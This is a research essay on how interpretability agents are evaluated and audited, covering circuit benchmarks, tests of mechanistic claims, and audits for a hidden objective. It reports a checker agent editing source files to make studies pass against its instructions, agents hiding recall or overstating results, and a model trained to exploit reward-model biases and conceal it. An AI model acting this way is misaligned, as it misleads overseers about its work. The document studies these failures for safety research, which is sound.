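In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of six published circuits. The best known performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The published account sorts the circuit's attention heads into groups, such as "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition heads", which steer the name movers away from the subject, John. Of the other five circuits, one performs IOI in a small Pythia model, and the rest complete a range of years, form acronyms, recall an object's colour and recall what is in a box.

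The agent examined one component at a time with three standard tools. One shows which tokens a head attends to. The logit lens shows which words a component's output makes more likely. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt and measures how the prediction changes. After each round of results, the agent had to propose two to five hypotheses and design experiments to tell them apart. It made 6,382 tool calls. A GPT-5 judge then compared the agent's descriptions with the experts', and a second measure checked whether the agent had sorted the components into the same groups as the experts had.

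On these measures, the agent seemed competitive with the experts, but it did only about as well as a baseline that wrote its explanation in a single pass and could not follow up.

The scoring may miss some of what the experiments contributed. The agent saw that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a published name mover, put more than 80% of its attention on the recipient's name, and it proposed five explanations. It then tried other verbs, reversed the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the person who has not yet acted, but does not do the same for companies or planets. It also said that this "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested. The published description doesn't mention any restriction to people, so if the agent was right, it had learned something new that a judge working from the published answer has no reason to reward.

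Other comparisons between agents and single-pass systems have had mixed results. Parkhamchuk and Payne's feature-labelling agent also did not outperform the simpler system it was compared with. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents which refined their explanations over several rounds predicted activations 7.7% more accurately on SAE features that are hard to interpret. One of these features, which responded to conceptual parallelism, had at first baffled the researchers. Follow-up experiments probably help most when the first look at the data doesn't settle the answer, which rarely happens with a well-known circuit.

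### Answers the model already knew

A model may also have read about the published circuit during training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without web access or experiments. It listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups by layer and number, and added only two that did not belong in the group where it put them. GPT-5, the judge, had also read about the circuit but recalled it less accurately. It got one of the four S-inhibition heads right and credited the discovery to Anthropic instead of to Wang and colleagues, who published it.

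Someone who read only the transcripts would have taken the agent's work for original research. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers contained mistakes even though it knew the findings.

To find out how much the answers depended on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results before either system saw them:

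reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α at 0 the results are genuine, and with α at 1 they are noise. Both systems performed well until α passed 0.7 and then got much worse, so they were not simply reciting the answer from memory. The experiment cannot show whether they relied on prior knowledge up to that point. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.7, the true peak shrinks to 0.27 and a false peak of 0.63 appears somewhere else. A system that knew the answer could ignore the false peak, but a careful analyst with no prior knowledge could also recover the pattern, because the false peak moves from prompt to prompt while the true one stays on the recipient's name.

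A model can also guess well without having memorised anything. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, which finds the contents of a named box, Claude said every time that it did not know the paper, but it often described an algorithm much like the published one: bind each object to its box, look up the box in the question, and copy the object. The task has few sensible solutions, so a plausible guess is often close.

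Researchers who grade agents by replication in other fields have checked for recall, with varying results. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools. A language-model judge found clear signs of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive signs in another 17, and one tool accounted for 17 of those 24 cases. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents could rarely identify the papers behind the anonymised materials they were given, and treats this as evidence against recall. That inference is reasonable for numerical results, which are hard to guess. It would be weaker for circuits because, as the entity-tracking example shows, a model can fail to recognise a paper and still produce its conclusion.

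### Errors in the answer key

Experts' descriptions are sometimes wrong, or true only of the prompts they studied. Haklay and colleagues tested an attention head that published work had described as a "previous-token" head. On a wider range of data, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They also examined the 40 "value fetcher" heads in the entity-tracking circuit, which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Over 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in just 2% of cases. For five heads, the logit lens usually ranked a wrong object from the prompt first. The description may fit the group's combined effect, but it fits many of the individual heads poorly. Grading against the published label would therefore penalize an agent that accurately reported what one of these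 heads does and reward an agent that remembered or guessed the label.

Three of the six published circuits come from GPT-2 small and share several heads, but they label some of these heads differently. Head 11 in layer 8 identifies the starting year in one circuit and copies capital letters in another. Head 8 in layer 5 is an "induction head" for IOI and an "information bridge" for acronyms. Both labels for a head could be correct if it performs one general operation that serves different purposes, or if it does several unrelated things. An agent that described the general operation might match neither label well. If the head does several unrelated things, it is too large a unit, and no single label would suit it.

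### Swapping one head for another

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score an agent's grouping of heads without a reference answer. The score is based on what they call functional interchangeability. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change the model's behavior very little.

An attention head has two separable sets of weights. The query and key weights (QK) decide which positions it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) decide what it copies from there. For each pair of heads, the experimenter swaps the QK weights, runs the model on 40 examples and measures how far the predictions move from the originals. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The experimenter then restores the model and does the same with the OV weights. The distance between the heads is the average of the two:

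dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

A standard measure called the silhouette score then checks whether the heads in a group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. If the two distances were reversed, it would score −0.5. The grouping's score is the average over all heads. Here are the results for five circuits, with averages over repeated runs for the two automated systems:

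| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, so they found some real structure. The agent beat the single-pass baseline on two circuits and lost on three, which is consistent with the judge's finding that the two are about equal. In four circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the experts, but the Pythia circuit showed no such relationship.

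The experts' groups score well above random but are far from tight, and their score for the object colours circuit is barely above zero. On three circuits, the agent's best run scored higher than the experts' groups. In the acronym circuit, the best runs of both systems reached 0.30, against the experts' 0.16. These groupings may be better than the published ones, or the high scores may be luck, since that circuit has only eight heads and the scores varied widely between runs.

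Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and say that it does not solve every problem they found. It scores the groups but not their descriptions, so swapping the descriptions of two correctly sorted groups would not change the score. Two heads that hardly affect the task would look interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. A head moved to another layer might fail because its inputs are different there, even if it does the same job as the head it replaces. The test also places every head in exactly one group, so it cannot show that a head has two jobs.

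### Circuits with planted answers

The surest way to stop a model from remembering the answer is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* with AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers with ground truth. Each began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting, which a compiler turned into a transformer. The transformer's makers then retrained it so that its weights looked more natural while each chosen component kept its part of the program. Khan and colleagues wrote descriptions for all 163 components and left out two IOI models because agents might remember that circuit.

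One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each x, and a head in the second layer averages those marks over all positions so far.

HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention, for up to three rounds. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found that the MLP's output was very different for x than for other letters. It then swapped outputs between the two kinds of token, and the studied model's answers changed almost exactly as if the tokens had been swapped. HyVE did less well on the head. It correctly described a running fraction but wrongly described the head as attending mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to every position. If it attended only to x's, it would average nothing but ones and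 could never produce a fraction.

HyVE also had to give each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property. In the description score below, a partly correct answer gets half credit. A description or task summary got a high mark only if two language-model judges agreed, and the judges' marks matched human ratings well.

| Model running HyVE | Role tags | Descriptions | Tasks | Code that ran |
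|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The 79% for role tags is less impressive given that a simple rule would score 64% without running an experiment. Tagging every MLP as a "mapper" and every attention head as an "aggregator" would be correct for 72 of the 120 MLPs and 32 of the 43 heads in this benchmark. The description scores are lower but probably a better guide to what the agents understood.

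The 83% for tasks has a similar weakness, because HyVE sees up to five examples of inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same information but no set procedure. Claude Code identified 77% of them, the same share as HyVE, although it performed a causal intervention on only 15 tasks and never loaded the model on four. Internal evidence still contributes something, since removing HyVE's observation stage lowered its task score with Claude from 0.75 to 0.57.

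Most of HyVE's failures came during validation. On a sample of 17 components, hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from their observations, but the tests of those hypotheses were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often didn't address the hypothesis. For example, one plan for checking the averaging head was to ablate it and see whether the fractions changed. That would show that the model needs the head, but not whether the head attends to the x's or to everything. Human raters agreed only moderately on which plans were sound, so the ranking of models is uncertain. Newer models will also probably make fewer coding errors.

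Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. They gave it ten components, deliberately including four that the model does not need. The last MLP is the most misleading of these four because its output points strongly towards the correct answer, yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. With Claude, HyVE described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. With Gemini, it got one fully right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

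Claude also worked out the role of a backup head. It first hypothesized that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head takes over when two others fail, and tested this by removing all three together. Accuracy dropped sharply, as the new hypothesis predicted. An agent that stopped after the first test would have dismissed a working part of the circuit.

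### Components given in advance

Both systems receive the circuit and a list of its components before they start. Haklay and colleagues' agent must give one unified account of each component and then place every component in a group. HyVE's instructions say that the listed components have already been identified as causally relevant. Neither agent can report that a head should be split in two, that two heads form a single unit, or that an important part is missing from the list. If the experts divided the network badly, an agent could still get a perfect score by describing the components as they did.

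Of anything in either study, the four unnecessary components in the Llama circuit come closest to testing the list. They usefully test whether an agent notices that a component doesn't matter, but the candidates are still whole heads and MLPs.

The planted circuits could support a harder test. Their makers know the correct components, so they could give an agent a list with one component missing or two merged, and score the agent on whether it objected. The benchmark would still favour the conventional units, because the makers trained each chosen head or MLP to implement its own part of a program. A naturally trained network hasn't been trained this way, and more than one circuit may explain its behaviour equally well.

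Some agents find the circuit themselves. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections from a model's computational graph, rewarding it for keeping the circuit faithful to the model's behaviour. The learned procedure also works on behaviours that were not in its training. The agent automates the choice of which connections belong to a circuit, but the graph still determines what those connections link.

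### Agents that check the research

Agents can also look for mistakes in interpretability research. Tan argued in his talk that by 2025 getting agents to run experiments was no longer the bottleneck, and he described a framework for checking research, MechEvalAgent. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, tested the framework on 30 pieces of research. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten replications and ten open-ended projects, and the other ten were published work by people.

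MechEvalAgent reads the plan, code and report, runs the code, and has a fresh session repeat the study without seeing the report. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. It usually took less than an hour, while people averaged 2.2 hours. The full system agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code.

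In one case it caught, an agent replicating the IOI study reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the published hypothesis. In the agent's own test, however, the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the expected conclusion. A judge that compared only the agent's conclusion with the published one, as in grading by replication, could have given it full marks.

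MechEvalAgent also found evidence against one agent's choice of components. The agent was studying how models recognise unanswerable questions and claimed to have found the circuit responsible. MechEvalAgent pointed out that, in the agent's own results, ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The human reviewer noted only that the justification was insufficient.

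Many of the 51 extra findings concern code that does not run or repeats itself, rather than errors of this kind. MechEvalAgent also counts a failure if any one of its three runs reports it. Three of the paper's authors served as the human reviewers, with one assigned to each study. They caught some problems that the agent missed, including a claim that a neuron plays a role across many tasks, which was based only on a result from translation.

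In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the source files to make a study pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files. Its tests of whether a finding generalises were also sometimes shallow. For some studies it checked only whether early layers played a similar role in another model, and the human reviewers did not accept this as evidence that the finding generalised.

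## Testing a mechanistic claim without trusting its units

An agent can run sound code, match a published account and still describe units that the network doesn't use. To catch this error, a test must be able to show that the network doesn't use those units. Suppose a language model completes "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". An agent reports that eight units in a middle layer compute whether the giver's name came first or second, and that later layers use the result to pick the other person. This claim covers both what the model computes and where, and either part could be wrong.

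### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could search for explanations by brute force.

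They first tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which the experimenter copies the chosen neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the formula predicts. 159 matches passed every test, including some for each formula.

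As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. Training one network on several gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

The disagreement is smaller than these totals suggest. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, the formulas "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" fit the same pairs of neurons, with every gate negated. Other explanations differ only in cases that no input can produce. For example, a neuron that receives "not both" and "neither" could be an OR of the two or a copy of "not both". These descriptions disagree only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which is impossible. Some of the ambiguity is real, though. Two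 different neurons in that network carry "at least one", so an agent that named either as the place where the network computes it would be choosing arbitrarily.

Language models show some of the same ambiguity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that an ordinary analysis would report in pretrained models from three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative groups that would suffice were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

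Researchers disagree about how much such alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits found from different inputs in Pythia models had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### A map that does the computing

Since a variable may spread across many neurons, researchers often let a learned function, called an alignment map, rearrange a layer's activations before they intervene. The map φ turns an activation h into new coordinates. The experimenter replaces some of these with coordinates from another prompt, then applies the inverse map:

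h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_other))

For the giver claim, the other prompt might be "Tom and Ana found a coin. Tom gave it to", where the giver's name comes first. After the swap, the model should treat the first name in the mango prompt as the giver and answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this score can be perfect for any algorithm that solves the task, if φ can be any invertible function and the network meets five conditions. The two that matter most are that no two inputs produce the same activation and that every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that leads to it. φ can then work as a lookup table that does all the computing itself. It can assign "second" to the activation of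 the mango prompt even if the network never computed who gave the mango. When the experimenter changes that entry to "first", the inverse of φ can return an activation that leads to "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm much like the one in the giver claim. A flexible map reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear map, limited here to rotations and reflections, followed the largest model's ability much more closely and approached 100% only after full training.

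Restricting φ to linear maps therefore removes the triviality, but it also restores the disputed assumption that the model stores the variable linearly, when it might store it along a curve. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own task accuracy, which suggests that they too can add some computation.

Another restriction is to require that a map also work on new inputs. The flexible maps worked on new prompts with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training.

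Neither restriction makes an explanation unique, because Méloux and colleagues used no learned map and still found 159 matches. When the evidence fits many explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends narrowing the class of explanations that researchers will accept. When the network itself contains several pathways that would each produce the behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions.

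### Predictions about new inputs and edits

The easiest way to test the giver claim is to check its predictions on new prompts. This requires no assumption about units, so it can support only the half of the claim about what the model computes. Ordinary prompts may not be enough even for that, because a model that named the person mentioned once would also answer "Juana". A better prompt would mention both people twice: "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana was hungry. Kristi gave it to". The giver claim still predicts "Juana" here, while the rival rule predicts neither name.

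An agent could write and run thousands of such prompts, but it could also favour prompts on which its claim was bound to succeed. The result for unseen names shows that randomly splitting prompts into training and test sets is not enough to guard against this. Someone other than the agent should decide what counts as new.

Testing where the computation happens requires changing the network, for example by deleting the weights that feed the eight units. If the claim is right, the model should still answer with one of the two names, but its accuracy should fall to about 50%. If the model produces nonsense instead, the edit has damaged something else. If accuracy stays high, either the claim is false or another pathway has taken over, as the backup head did in the Llama circuit that adds three numbers.

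A fall to 50% would support the claim that the answer depends on these units, but it would not show that they compute the giver's position, since they might only pass on a result from an earlier layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats establishing a part's role as a separate step after showing that the part has a causal effect.

Changing a network's inputs has an advantage over changing its activations, because it only produces internal states that the network can reach by itself. Forcing a value into the middle of a network may activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the answer changes as predicted but by a route the network does not ordinarily use. On the pragmatic view, an explanation supported by such a test can still be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering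 a declared set of questions, such as what the network would output if a given activation had a different value.

Declaring the questions in advance matters more when an agent does the testing. Scores based on ablation can change with seemingly minor choices, such as what replaces the missing activation, and an agent could try twenty versions and report the best. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work showing that two common scores can rise under optimisation while the predictions and explanations stay the same. A high score also doesn't mean that every listed part matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits, and two of them could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

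### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability agents could easily make the same mistake. An agent that tests 10,000 units at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 500 false discoveries even if no unit is related to givers. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each unit must pass at 0.0005%.

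A correction of this kind accounts for chance findings, but some methods find structure in any network, as the labelled entries from randomly initialised transformers showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on a null network, one built to lack the supposed mechanism. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map would fail this test because it also scores 100% on random weights.

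The choice of null determines what the comparison can show. Fully random weights test whether the result depends on training. A partly trained model tests whether the supposed mechanism appears along with the ability, which the 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to acquire around training step 3,000. The most relevant null for an ontology is a random rotation of the activations, applied before the agent chooses its units. If the rotated units do as well as the original ones, the original ones are not special.

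*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such artefacts a low bar. A trained model does contain information about who gave the mango, and units that pick it up incidentally would also beat a random network. The test is easy to automate and takes about as much work as repeating the analysis for each null, but an agent free to choose its null could pick the one that is easiest to beat.

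### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to test a whole account of a behaviour at once. An account of what matters inside a network also implies what doesn't matter. The experimenter replaces everything that supposedly doesn't matter and checks whether the behaviour persists.

According to the giver claim, the only relevant information in the eight units is whether the giver's name came first or second. So their activations on the mango prompt should be interchangeable with those from any other prompt where the giver came second, such as "Tom and Ana found a coin. Ana gave it to". The experimenter picks such a prompt at random and copies its eight activations into the mango run. For parts of the network outside the account, the experimenter copies in activations from prompts picked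 at random without that restriction. A full account would also have to list the parts that carry the two names, and those keep their own activations. If the account is right, the model should still answer "Juana".

A common score is the share of the model's performance that survives, averaged over many prompts:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L_model is the normal loss, and L_random is the loss when all the activations come from unrelated prompts. If these are 0.2 and 3.2, and the loss after scrubbing is 0.8, the account recovers 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%.

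Causal scrubbing requires units that the experimenter can replace separately, but they need not be features. The replacements create combinations of activations that no real prompt would produce. Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* used the method to refine accounts of how a small language model performs induction and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

A wrong ontology can still pass the test if its units don't affect later layers, just as idle heads pass when researchers swap them. The experimenter can catch this with the opposite swap, from a prompt where the giver came first, which should change the answer to "Kristi". An account in which nearly every detail matters can also pass, because the experimenter then has almost nothing to replace.

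A test that replaces dictionary entries can also give a misleading result if it leaves the residual error in place, because the error may still carry the real signal and keep the answer correct. Replacing the residual error as well would prevent this.

Once an account is written in a formal language, an agent can test it with causal scrubbing on thousands of prompts without human help. But an agent optimizing for a high score could keep adding detail to the account until the score rose. A scorer could discourage this by penalizing the account for each activation it protects from scrubbing, although the size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary.

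### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes a test that doesn't need human-readable units. The center's *Competing with sampling* would judge an explanation by how well it helps an algorithm estimate a network's average output. The proposal builds on *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which studied how to make reasonable estimates by treating quantities as independent until an argument shows otherwise.

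The standard of comparison is random sampling. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. An explanation passes if an algorithm that reads it can do at least as well in the same computing time:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling the network's behavior would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

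The explanation may be as long as the network and as hard to read. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) presents this as an advantage, since some properties of a network may have no short explanation that people could understand. The claim about the giver would pass this test only if it improved an estimate, such as how often the model names the giver by mistake.

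Someone could cheat by writing an explanation that just states the answer. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center splits each input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average in a randomly chosen context. An explanation of limited length could not list the answer for every context. For the giver claim, the context could be the verb and the object, with the names varying.

The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure, not from examples. If it tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 each time, it may count those 100 outputs but may not assume the rest are the same unless the explanation gives a reason.

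The most useful estimates are the hardest to check. If the three conditions share a hidden cause and occur together once in a billion inputs, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is a billion times too low, but three million samples would almost certainly include no such case. The Alignment Research Center does not require the algorithm to verify the explanation it receives, because it wants a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness of training. Skipping verification may be reasonable when the explanation comes from a trusted procedure, but an agent with a reason to mislead could exploit the omission.

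So far, the approach has worked mainly on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow the means, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without using features or labels. Their best method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times better. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports relative errors that were sometimes under 30% for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computation. However, the method performs worse on deeper networks.

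In 2026, AIcrowd and the Alignment Research Center ran a public contest to test how far people and language models could improve such estimates. They allowed unlimited help from language models, partly to see how much progress the models could make on a clear numerical target. In the first phase, on random networks 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

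*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a contest entry, scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. It used the same well-spaced input points for every network and a faster way of multiplying matrices. Both methods were legitimate, but they required no insight into any particular network.

The organisers also warned that contestants could hack the program that counted computation, for example by changing numbers in memory. For the second phase, they banned all computation outside that program and made the networks wider and shallower to favour methods that use the networks' structure. An agent could run this test at scale only if the judge can reliably measure the agent's computation.

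### The assumptions that remain

Each test still depends on a choice by the tester, and each can pass some kind of wrong account:

| Test | What the tester chooses | A wrong account that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Which inputs count as new | Another algorithm with the same outputs |
| Edits | Which parts to change, and how | Units that carry a result but don't compute it |
| Null network | Which null to use | Units that pick up information incidentally |
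| Causal scrubbing | Which parts to replace separately | Idle units |
| Estimation | Which averages to estimate | A false claim of independence that matters only for rare events |

Researchers can test a mechanistic claim without assuming that dictionary entries are features, and estimation shows that they don't need human concepts either. They can also drop the assumption of linearity if they require success on genuinely new material. Neurons and weights exist by design, so a tester can edit them without any theory of features.

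But every test needs a range of inputs, since an explanation may hold for simple sentences about gifts and fail on others. Every test also needs to restrict the explanation, for example by requiring a simple map or by limiting its length or the computation it can use. Otherwise, the explanation can do the computation itself instead of describing how the network does it. An agent should not set these limits for its own claims. Researchers can measure how often a test accepts false explanations only in networks whose mechanism they know, such as those with planted circuits.

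If the giver claim passed all five tests, an auditor could reasonably conclude that, on prompts like these, the eight units carry information that the answer depends on. The tests would not show that these units are the model's only representation of the giver, or that they describe the model better than another set would.

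## Safety audits that search a fixed list of features

Safety auditors often want to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden loyalty or a habit of deceiving users. This is harder than showing that a few units carry some piece of information, because the auditor has to rule out every place where the model could encode the trait. If the auditor searches only a fixed list of dictionary entries, finding nothing doesn't rule out a trait encoded outside that list.

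### How the search works and what it can miss

Suppose a company wants to know whether its shopping assistant secretly favours one supplier. The auditor trains or downloads an SAE for the assistant's activations and has a language model label the entries. The auditor then searches the labels for worrying concepts such as "brand bias" or "concealing information from the user", runs the assistant on a set of prompts and records which of those entries are active. The auditor can follow up these leads by questioning the assistant or amplifying the active entries. An auditor with no particular suspicion can instead check the entries most active on ordinary prompts for labels that seem out of place.

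Either way, the auditor can miss the favouritism even if the assistant represents it:

- The dictionary has no entry for it, perhaps because the concept is too rare to earn one.
- Several narrow entries split the concept between them, or a more specific entry has absorbed part of it. If the auditor reads only the 50 most active entries at each token, all the fragments may fall below the cut.
- The entry exists, but its label is something harmless like "product comparisons".
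- The signal is in the residual error, so no entry is active.
- The dictionary learned from the wrong data. General web text may contain nothing like the documents or conversations that gave the assistant its preference.

Even with a perfect dictionary, the prompts might never trigger the favouritism, or the auditor might see the right entry and not pursue it. More prompts and runs can fix those two problems, but they can't add a missing entry to the dictionary.

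### Repeated runs with the same gaps

Let c be the share of dangerous concepts that the entries cover, and let p be the chance that one run catches a covered concept. After n independent runs, the share of dangerous concepts that the auditor has missed is

miss rate = 1 − c[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

For example, if c = 0.8 and p = 0.7, one run catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of dangerous concepts and misses 44%. A second run lowers the miss rate to 27%, and five runs lower it to just over 20%. More runs can't lower it below 20%, because no run can find a concept that the dictionary doesn't cover.

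If a second dictionary also covers 80% of the concepts and its gaps are unrelated to the first one's, a single run with each misses 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%. This is better than any number of runs with one dictionary, which would still miss at least 20%. The gaps are probably related, though, because developers tend to train dictionaries on similar text with similar methods. If half of what the first dictionary lacks is also missing from the second, one run with each misses 22%, and repeated runs can reduce this to 10% but no further.

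The example treats c as known, but in a real audit it is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous concepts in a model.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and asked human auditors to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of the model acquired the objective. This version was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on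 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, an auditor had to find the common cause, which was that the model was exploiting what it believed about reward models. Three of the four teams found it, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. This is evidence that a dictionary can help people find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that they need one, because semantic search, which retrieves training documents by their meaning, also worked well in this game.

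In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools. A single run succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would do about as well, at 43%, if somebody always recognised a correct answer. So the parallel agents probably shared some weaknesses, or the outer loop missed some correct findings.

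Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. However, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. The first SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A developer can train an SAE on all of its own model's training data, but an outside auditor usually can't.

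Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran their own version, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably improve the success rate in any combination of tools. Its features let the agents see individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none represented the reward-model bias that connected them.

The tool that did help was a natural language autoencoder, which has no list of entries. It consists of two language models. One describes an activation in ordinary prose, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

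L = E‖h − R(text)‖², where the first model writes the text after reading h, and R is the second model

Agents with this tool could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

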